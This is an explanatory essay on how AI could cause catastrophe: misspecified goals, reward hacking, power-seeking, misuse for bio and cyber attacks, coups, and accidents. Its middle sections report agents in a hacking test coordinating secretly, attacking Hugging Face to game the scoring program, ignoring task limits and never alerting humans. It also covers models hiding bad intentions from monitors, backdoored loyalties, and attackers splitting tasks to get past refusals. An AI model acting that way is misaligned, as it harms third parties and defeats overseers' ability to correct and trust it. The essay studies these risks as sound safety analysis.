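The company spends 20 on each, which gives a value of 20 and leaves 60 unspent. It then hands the budget to an AI and rewards it only for speed.

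| Stage | Speed | Safety | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI takes over | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The AI has spent the idle money on speed | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| It has taken half of the safety budget | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| It has taken nearly all of the safety budget | 99 | 1 | about 10 |
| It has taken everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, pursuing the faulty goal doubles the true value, and a manager who reviewed the project then would be pleased. But once the idle money is gone, the AI can increase speed only by taking money from safety. After speed passes about 96, the company is worse off than before it used AI. It would have done best by spending 50 each on speed and safety, for a value of 50.

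*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose goal counts only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose the goal counts speed but omits safety. If any safety were left, the robot could exchange a little of it for more speed, so it would not have settled yet.

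In the railway example, the lowest level is zero, which limits the loss. According to a second theorem, the loss has no limit when the missing attributes can fall far enough and nothing can keep overall value up while any attribute grows or shrinks forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the community's well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they reward the system for the first two. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls. In this example, it ends up below its starting level whichever two attributes they reward.

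The result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) depends on a robot that keeps optimising one fixed goal as far as it can. One concern in NeurIPS's published review of the paper was how far the results apply to real settings. Things that people value also don't always compete. For example, better brakes can make a railway both safer and faster.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider another objection, which they credit to Neth: a goal might take account of everything people value, but too crudely. They show that such a goal can still be catastrophic. In their simplest example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains crash. The AI gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash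 1.0, so it chooses the crash.

Twenty on/off switches have more than a million possible settings, and a goal that misjudged just one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. However, this proves only that such goals exist. A system that had learned to avoid a million crashes would be unlikely to rate one particular crash above everything else. The danger is greater when a system searches very hard for the highest-rated option, because the search tends to find options that its goal overrates.

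### Rewarding the appearance of success

Developers can reward only what a test or a person can observe. If a system can earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted, training may teach it to do that. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In a recent case, an agent whose task was to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

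Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 10% of the time, while cheating goes unnoticed 30% of the time. Cheating then earns three times as much reward on average, so training makes it more common. If the task is impossible, honest attempts earn nothing, so cheating earns more reward even if it is usually caught.

More careful checking helps, but the checks have to keep improving. OpenAI reports that reward hacks have grown more complex as its models have become more capable.

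### Learning the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when developers reward the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied agents that kept their skills in new situations but used them to pursue the wrong goal. In its best-known experiment, an agent learned to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin on the way.

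During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same actions, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal was right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) separates this problem from incompetence, such as falling into a pit in the new level, by requiring that the system could have achieved the intended goal.

An AI with the wrong goal can do more harm as it becomes more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that predicts the results of its actions and then scores those results. If the scoring is wrong, better predictions help the system plan more competently towards the wrong result.

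### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

Most faulty goals would do limited harm if an AI system pursued them only with the means its developers provided. The fear of catastrophe rests on the further argument that capable systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

Besides the paperclip factory, Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computers to work on the problem, using even the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Open Philanthropy explains the worry that such a system might understand perfectly well what people wanted and still pursue the goal it had.

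An AI could seek power or try to survive even if its goal mentions neither, because staying on and having more resources can make the goal easier to achieve. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. Its overall chance is 56%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 70%, so a system that always chose the plan most likely to succeed would disable it. It would not need to fear death or dislike people to do this. Humans have wiped out many species by taking their land, usually without wishing them harm.

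A modest goal might not remove the problem. An AI with the goal of making exactly 100 paperclips could make them and then keep building better instruments to check its count. But an AI that stopped when it was 99% sure would have little use for more resources.

The argument also applies only to broad agents that would consider such plans, not to a chess program that searches only through moves on the board.

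### From a faulty goal to a catastrophe

Several things would have to go wrong before a fault of this kind did worldwide harm.

| Step | Why it might happen | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A capable system has a faulty goal | People can't fully describe or measure what they value | Most errors are small or harmless |
| Testing misses the fault | New situations differ from the tests, or the system behaves better when it recognises a test | Developers can release systems gradually and repair faults as they appear |
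| The system puts the goal above everything else | Developers reward persistence and success | Training also teaches limits, and may not produce one overriding goal |
| It gains resources and avoids correction | Both help with many goals | It needs skill and access, and people and other AI systems may resist |
| It does enormous harm before people stop it | It can work quickly and run many copies | It depends on computers and electricity that people control |

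Testing is less reassuring than it used to be. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer could still discover the fault after release, but only if the system noticeably misbehaved before causing a disaster.

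The third step is the most doubtful. Training doesn't have to produce a machine that scores every possible future by a single standard, as Bostrom's imaginary machines do. It strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards, which could be a loose collection of habits, rules and aims. Language models also learn from human writing, where people who want something usually care about other things too, which limits what they will do to get it.

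A system can be dangerous without being perfectly single-minded if its other concerns are too weak to stop it when they matter. Companies may weaken those concerns by accident, because customers pay for agents that keep working when a task gets difficult.

The last two steps require abilities that no system has clearly shown. Chan and colleagues suggest that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. To keep running for long, these systems would need people or robots to maintain the hardware. They might earn money to pay for this help or deceive people into providing it, but each additional helper could notice what was going on.

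### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of computer-hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone and had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not provide a way in.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate with each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. By 11 July, about 700 of them were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release,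 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

Much of this happened because some tasks were impossible or very hard. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Flaws in the test set-up also meant that the agents could reach real systems.

The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But they had read the test's public documentation and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions.

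METR had AI agents examine the written reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several motives:

| Motive found in the reasoning | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
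| Helping other agents | 21 |

The attack was pointless even as a way to cheat, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how an agent had found the flag. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received full marks.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board joined the attack. METR's search found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

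### What the attack shows about goals

The agents sought login details, computing resources and control of other systems, although nobody had told them to. This is good evidence for one part of the resource argument, which is that an agent with a narrow task may decide to acquire more power if it expects that to help. It also shows that an agent can recognise a limit and still ignore it.

There is much less evidence that the agents wanted to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might produce useful information for the others. One still had a large budget left when it decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, because staying switched on is useful only if it serves the goal. But the agents' goal seems to have changed from completing their own task to helping the group.

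OpenAI thinks the secret communication arose because it had trained agents to cooperate in other settings. If so, this was partly a case of learning the wrong goal, because the agents had learned to cooperate but had not learned when cooperation was forbidden. Reward hacking contributed too. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents searched their test systems for hidden files and other shortcuts more and more often, and that training reinforced this behaviour.

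METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose during training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR says that to find the causes, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and examine training data. Ideally, they would also train models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

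The conditions were unusual, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack software and had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board, though many may not have found it. In an early account by Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. METR found that agents were far more focused on deceiving the scoring program than on hiding from people. About 7% of the records it examined contained false entries that agents had created, but the entries it found were small tests.

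METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although the same model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable and says it could not rule out deliberate deception.

One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That seems fair for the first three steps towards catastrophe, but the incident is weaker evidence for the last two, because Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually shut the agents out and the damage was limited.

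### Faults in other models

Agents had also cheated before the July attack. METR reported in May 2026 that they often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Companies most want capable agents for these tasks, since people can do the easy ones without much help.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests found the fault before the public could use the model, but more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that OpenAI's first repairs were not enough. Shelving a release also doesn't protect anyone from a model that its developer continues to use internally.

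### Passing a fault on

AI systems that help build their successors could pass on their faults. AI agents already write and filter training data, judge other models' answers and analyse safety test results. A model that had learned to favour convincing answers over correct ones might give convincing mistakes high marks. The next model would learn from those marks, even though no system had intended to corrupt it.

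A more capable system might do this deliberately. If it wanted its successor to share its goal, it could alter the training data or hide bad test results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calls the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation is misaligned and more capable than the last. This could happen without an intelligence explosion if developers trusted AI with enough of the work.

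Human reviewers see very little of what AI systems do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand records of agent activity, or roughly 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

METR's investigation shows how an AI reviewer can miss a fault. One of the attacking agents had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with a harmless-sounding description. The AI that METR used to analyse the records did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR then asked a second AI to review the case, and that AI suggested the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR found no sign that either AI had lied, but a developer who relied only on the AIs' reports would have underestimated the problem.

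Nobody has shown that faults would get worse from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation had 20% more faults than the last, there would be about two and a half times as many after five generations, but if developers cut the number by 20% each time, about a third would remain. Like its developers, a misaligned AI might not know how to give a successor the goal it wanted.

Developers can make inherited flaws less likely by keeping some human-written tests and using monitors that were trained differently. They would also need to keep enough skilled people to understand the results. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to spot problems and the opportunity to fix them.

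### What reduces these failures

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by changing an incomplete goal as the results come in. In the railway example, the company could wait until the AI reached a speed of 80 and then reward safety instead. The AI would start moving money back to safety, and the value would rise from 40, reaching 50 when the two budgets were equal. The company would then have to step in again before speed suffered. This works only if people notice the problem and the AI lets them change its goal.

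Another approach is to limit how hard a system searches. Cross and colleagues point to the quantilizer, a design proposed in 2016 that chooses at random from a set of highly rated actions. Suppose the highest-rated of 1,000 possible plans would be a disaster. An ordinary optimiser would always choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the best 10% would have a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. That is much safer for a single decision, but over 100 such decisions the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The quantilizer also performs somewhat worse, which makes it harder to sell.

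OpenAI increasingly grades agents on how they complete a task as well as whether they do, and rewards them for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely. This addresses the incentive to cheat on impossible tasks, but if the reward for stopping is too high, agents may learn to call difficult tasks impossible. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

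Safeguards around a model can help even if its goals remain faulty. In OpenAI's tests, adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the model's attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 2% of 50,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten that attack, and one of them might share what it finds.

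Monitoring the models' written reasoning looks promising too. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the attack, so detecting that attack was an easier test than detecting an unfamiliar one. The method also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning, because a model that lost rewards for revealing bad intentions might learn to hide them.

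AI could also do some of the safety research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. That single result doesn't show that they could do the rest, especially since much safety research has no reliable score to aim for. An automated researcher rewarded for making models look safe has the same incentive to cheat as the agents in ExploitGym. People would still have to check whether the models were safer or had only learned to pass the test.

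## How could people use human-level AI to cause a catastrophe?

AI could give people who want to do great harm the skills or helpers they lack. A terrorist might use it to make a dangerous virus, a hostile state to cut off other countries' electricity, and a would-be dictator to replace soldiers who might refuse his orders. AI has already done most of the work in at least one spying operation. In biology, the largest laboratory trial found that AI did not clearly help beginners, but it tested models from mid-2025. AI-assisted coups are still hypothetical.

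### Skill and the wish to do harm

Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and most of those people don't know how. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. A patient expert adviser might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, and human-level AI could give anyone such an adviser.

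Bostrom's reasoning about an easily made atomic bomb also applies to existing weapons if AI makes them easier to produce. If one in a million of the people able to make such a weapon tries to use it each year, there would be one attempt a century if 10,000 people could make it, and ten a year if 10 million could.

The calculation assumes that the newcomers would be as peaceful as the experts. They might be less peaceful, because scientists train for years among colleagues who may notice odd behavior, and someone who learns from a chatbot doesn't. But most mass murderers use guns, knives or vehicles, which need little preparation, and may not want to spend months on careful laboratory work.

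Most attempts would also fail. If one attacker in ten could get the materials, one in five of those had the practical skill to finish, and half of those escaped detection, only 1% would succeed. Ten attempts a year would then lead to one success a decade. That would still be terrible if each success could start a pandemic, but it is a hundredth of the rate in the first calculation. Governments would probably also tighten controls after the first few attempts.

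Forecasters also expect the risk of a human-caused outbreak to rise more slowly than beginners' laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a hypothetical future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful at laboratory work. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of such an outbreak.

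### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can supply practical skill. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a stock list.

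Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but because there were only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

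The tasks were harder than almost anyone had predicted. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. Their error is a reason not to rely too heavily on their forecast about outbreaks.

People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial had produced too few successes, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

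One explanation for the small benefit is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can demonstrate techniques. Another explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. They found that only 29 people in the AI group ended up trying a plan that could have worked, although the original results implied that 56 had chosen suitable materials. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

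That is a success rate of 41% for people with a workable plan. Those people may have been the most careful workers, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and a new trial could show a larger benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because they think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

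People have given similar warnings before. In 2008 one writer imagined a world where practically anybody of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. By 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* was describing the danger from amateur biologists as one of the field's "myths". Those amateurs did not become a threat, but they had no adviser that could answer their questions, so their record is only mildly reassuring about AI.

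AI's advantage is much clearer in biology tasks done on a computer than in hands-on lab work. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable plans for recreating a virus, as Transformer reports in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

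AISI also said that beginners with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but that doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55% of the internet-only group kept cells growing, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult.

### Beginners or experts?

The trial provided a working laboratory and materials, so it can't show whether AI would help an attacker obtain either. It also can't show how much AI helps experts, who may gain more than beginners because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London argues that AI amplifies expertise people already have, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report.

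The number of successful attacks depends heavily on whether AI helps experts or beginners. Suppose AI helps only 10,000 experts, who make one attempt a century between them, and raises their chance of success from 5% to 50%. They would succeed on average once every 200 years instead of once every 2,000. If AI instead gave 10 million beginners a 5% chance, and they made attempts at the same rate per person, they would make ten attempts a year and succeed on average once every two years. Experts could still be the greater danger if their weapons were far deadlier, or if they worked for a government that ordered them to build one.

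Real cases are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got around Claude's restrictions after it refused their requests. But Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Indian police investigated a doctor and others who allegedly used chatbots to learn about the poison ricin, and it isn't clear whether the answers helped them.

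### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and set thresholds at which they add more protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

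Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. CB-1 is already serious, because a known virus could start a pandemic if it spread easily and few people were immune. Nerve agents and ricin don't spread from person to person, so an attacker would have to deliver them to each place separately.

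A new weapon could be worse if existing medicines and vaccines didn't work against it. Mirror bacteria would be an extreme example. Biologists already use specialised AI to design simple viruses. Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that 16 AI-designed genomes had produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, and trained scientists had to build and test them.

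The line between the two thresholds is not entirely firm. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision about Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also reworded the threshold in 2026. CB-2 had referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that a model now meets the threshold only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

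Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version sounds harder to meet. An AI could save a weapons team years of work without being able to replace its best scientist. MCNAIR's review of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 also found that Anthropic's assessment depended on tests that take a lot of human labour. Such tests are hard to repeat properly when a company releases a new model every few weeks.

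### AI in cyberattacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. Bengio and colleagues note that AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only for important decisions. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

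When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, they knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had directed or wanted the attack. Someone planning an attack could give similar agents a target.

In September 2026, AISI reported on tests of how well an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards turned off, could attack simulated computer networks. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Nobody had requested these attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The figures therefore reflect both ability and willingness to break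 the rules, and a user who asked for such an attack might see a higher success rate.

That same month, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* (2026). This level, the highest in the company's safety framework, covers models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

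### From costly to catastrophic

Even very damaging cyberattacks have so far fallen well short of a global catastrophe. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. That is a tenth of the financial loss that the MIT AI Risk Initiative counts as catastrophic. The shipping company Maersk, one of the worst hit, rebuilt its computer network in about ten days.

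To kill people on a large scale, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off electricity or clean water in many regions at once and cause damage that takes months to repair. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand.

Power and water companies use different equipment and software, so attackers have to study each system separately. Skilled attackers are scarce, which limits how many systems they can study. Thousands of AI agents could do this work at the same time, which might turn a local attack into a global one. But few people would have a reason to attack on that scale. Criminals need victims who can still pay, and a government would risk a war.

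AI can also help defenders, who can use the same skill to find flaws and repair them. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. An attacker might need only one of the remaining flaws, but would have fewer to look for if the others were repaired.

Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends largely on who gets the best tools first and how quickly they can use them. Bengio and colleagues point out that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes defenders in critical industries slow to adopt them. A water company, for example, may not trust a tool that nobody has tested for safety, while attackers don't need that assurance. Rules that stop models from answering any question about hacking could make matters worse by keeping useful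 tools from defenders.

### A coup with fewer people

A coup needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Germany in 1920, the leaders of the Kapp Putsch took Berlin but gave up within days, because officials refused to work for them and millions of workers went on strike.

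Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could let a person seize power with less cooperation from others. AI could replace reluctant officials as well as soldiers. People can also lose political power without a coup, but a coup could happen faster and leave one person in charge.

A plot with fewer participants would also be easier to hide, and so much safer for its leader. Suppose a coup needs 5,000 people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it beforehand. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 50 people, that chance would be about 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plotters influence one another.

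The plotter might be a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Someone with secret access to the best models could use them to persuade particular decision-makers, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Someone who controlled a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty. An army might then buy thousands of systems that passed every test but obeyed one person when he gave a signal.

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden goals, but nobody has established that this would work in practice. Some experts believe good security would prevent people from planting such goals. Checks by people outside the company and a rule that nobody can change a model alone would make it harder. Someone who already ran both the company and its security team would be much more difficult to stop.

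There are reasons to doubt that such a coup is close. Armies still depend on people to fight, repair equipment and deliver fuel. Other groups would probably have capable AI too, and could use it to discover or resist the plot. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which it might do more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But whoever controlled the training could remove that refusal. A plotter also wouldn't need to automate the whole army if a smaller force could seize the capital and the other soldiers waited to see who won.

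A coup in one country would not usually be a global catastrophe. It could become one if the country had a decisive lead in AI and its new ruler used that lead to dominate the rest of the world. The dictatorship could also last unusually long, because a ruler with automated forces would have less reason to fear a mutiny.

### Access limits and refusals

The simplest way to keep a dangerous ability from attackers is to limit who can use it. Anthropic gives direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 only to organisations and individuals it has vetted. The public gets Claude Fable 5.1, which has stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Vetting lets vaccine researchers and security teams use Mythos, but it depends on Anthropic recognising dishonest applicants. An attacker might also steal the model or an approved user's login details.

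For everyone else, companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to block what gets through. These safeguards have not always worked well. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm as well as research. GTG-1002 claimed to work for a security company and gave Claude its attack as small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A stricter filter would catch more of these tasks but also block more legitimate security work.

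Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to make AI useful for medical research while preventing people from using it to build biological weapons. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times.

### When anyone can download the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Users can remove its refusals with further training, and the developer can't see what they do with the model or take it back. The best open-weight models usually lag behind the best closed ones, so access limits and refusals mainly delay misuse.

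That time is getting shorter, at least for cyberattacks. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons. The gap may be different in biology, but if open-weight models are less than a year behind there too, some have probably caught up with the earliest of the models that prompted those safeguards.

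Developers of open-weight models can leave information about dangerous viruses out of the training data, so that users can extract less of it from the model. Bengio and colleagues caution that many safeguards for biology still lack thorough testing and that users can remove many of them from open-weight models. Most specialised AI tools for biology are also open-weight, and their safeguards tend to lag behind those of general-purpose models.

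A delay of four to seven months gives defenders time to repair many software flaws, but not to build vaccine factories or install air filters in most public buildings.

### Controls on materials

Controls on materials still work even when an attacker has an AI that refuses no requests. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the order matches a dangerous organism. Bengio and colleagues consider this screening important because ordering DNA is probably the most straightforward way to make modified pathogens. Screening protects people well only if nearly all suppliers take part, and a list of known dangers is less useful against a new design. Biosecurity experts gave new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA "tempered praise", according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

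None of these safeguards has to be perfect if an attacker must get past all of them. If AI filters, DNA screening and police work each stopped 80% of lone attackers, and getting past one didn't make it easier to get past the next, only 0.8% would get through. The research organisation RAND recommends this kind of layered approach, combining limits on access and materials with detection and deterrence.

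These layers do much less against a government, which has its own laboratories and can order its scientists to take part. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) says that other countries mostly have to deter state programmes instead of blocking them. Deterrence works only if investigators can identify the attacker and the attacker cares about being punished. A government that wants to survive may back down, but a cult that welcomes the end of the world won't, so controls on materials would matter most against people who can't be deterred.

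## How could an accident with AI grow to global scale?

An accident with AI could reach global scale if one fault hit thousands of organisations at once, or if it spread through power grids or weapons systems faster than people could react. Nothing like this happened in 2026. AI agents broke into real companies during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The break-ins did little damage, but some went unnoticed for months. Larger accidents become more likely as companies give agents more important work while people check less of it.

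### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to step in.

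Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. The light only showed that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor, and the operators' decision made sense given what they could see.

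Unexpected combinations become much more common as a system grows. Twenty parts can form 190 pairs, while 200 parts can form 19,900. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. That many agents could form about 450 million pairs. Most of them never interact with each other, but nobody could test every pair that might interact.

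Safety measures add parts too, and Perrow warned that they can cause accidents of their own. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. The worst AI break-ins of 2026 also happened while companies were testing how dangerous their models were.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, and found that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology for years with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe. Crews rehearse constantly, several people watch each operation, and officers reward sailors who report their own mistakes.

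The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to show high reliability, but Sagan found a series of near misses that supported Perrow's theory.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because almost any accident looks complex afterwards. But even if the Berkeley researchers are right, the safety of aircraft carriers is only limited reason to expect that AI can be run safely. A navy flies the same kinds of aircraft for decades, so its crews learn how those aircraft fail, whereas AI companies replace their models within months and can't fully explain how any of them works.

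### The Flash Crash

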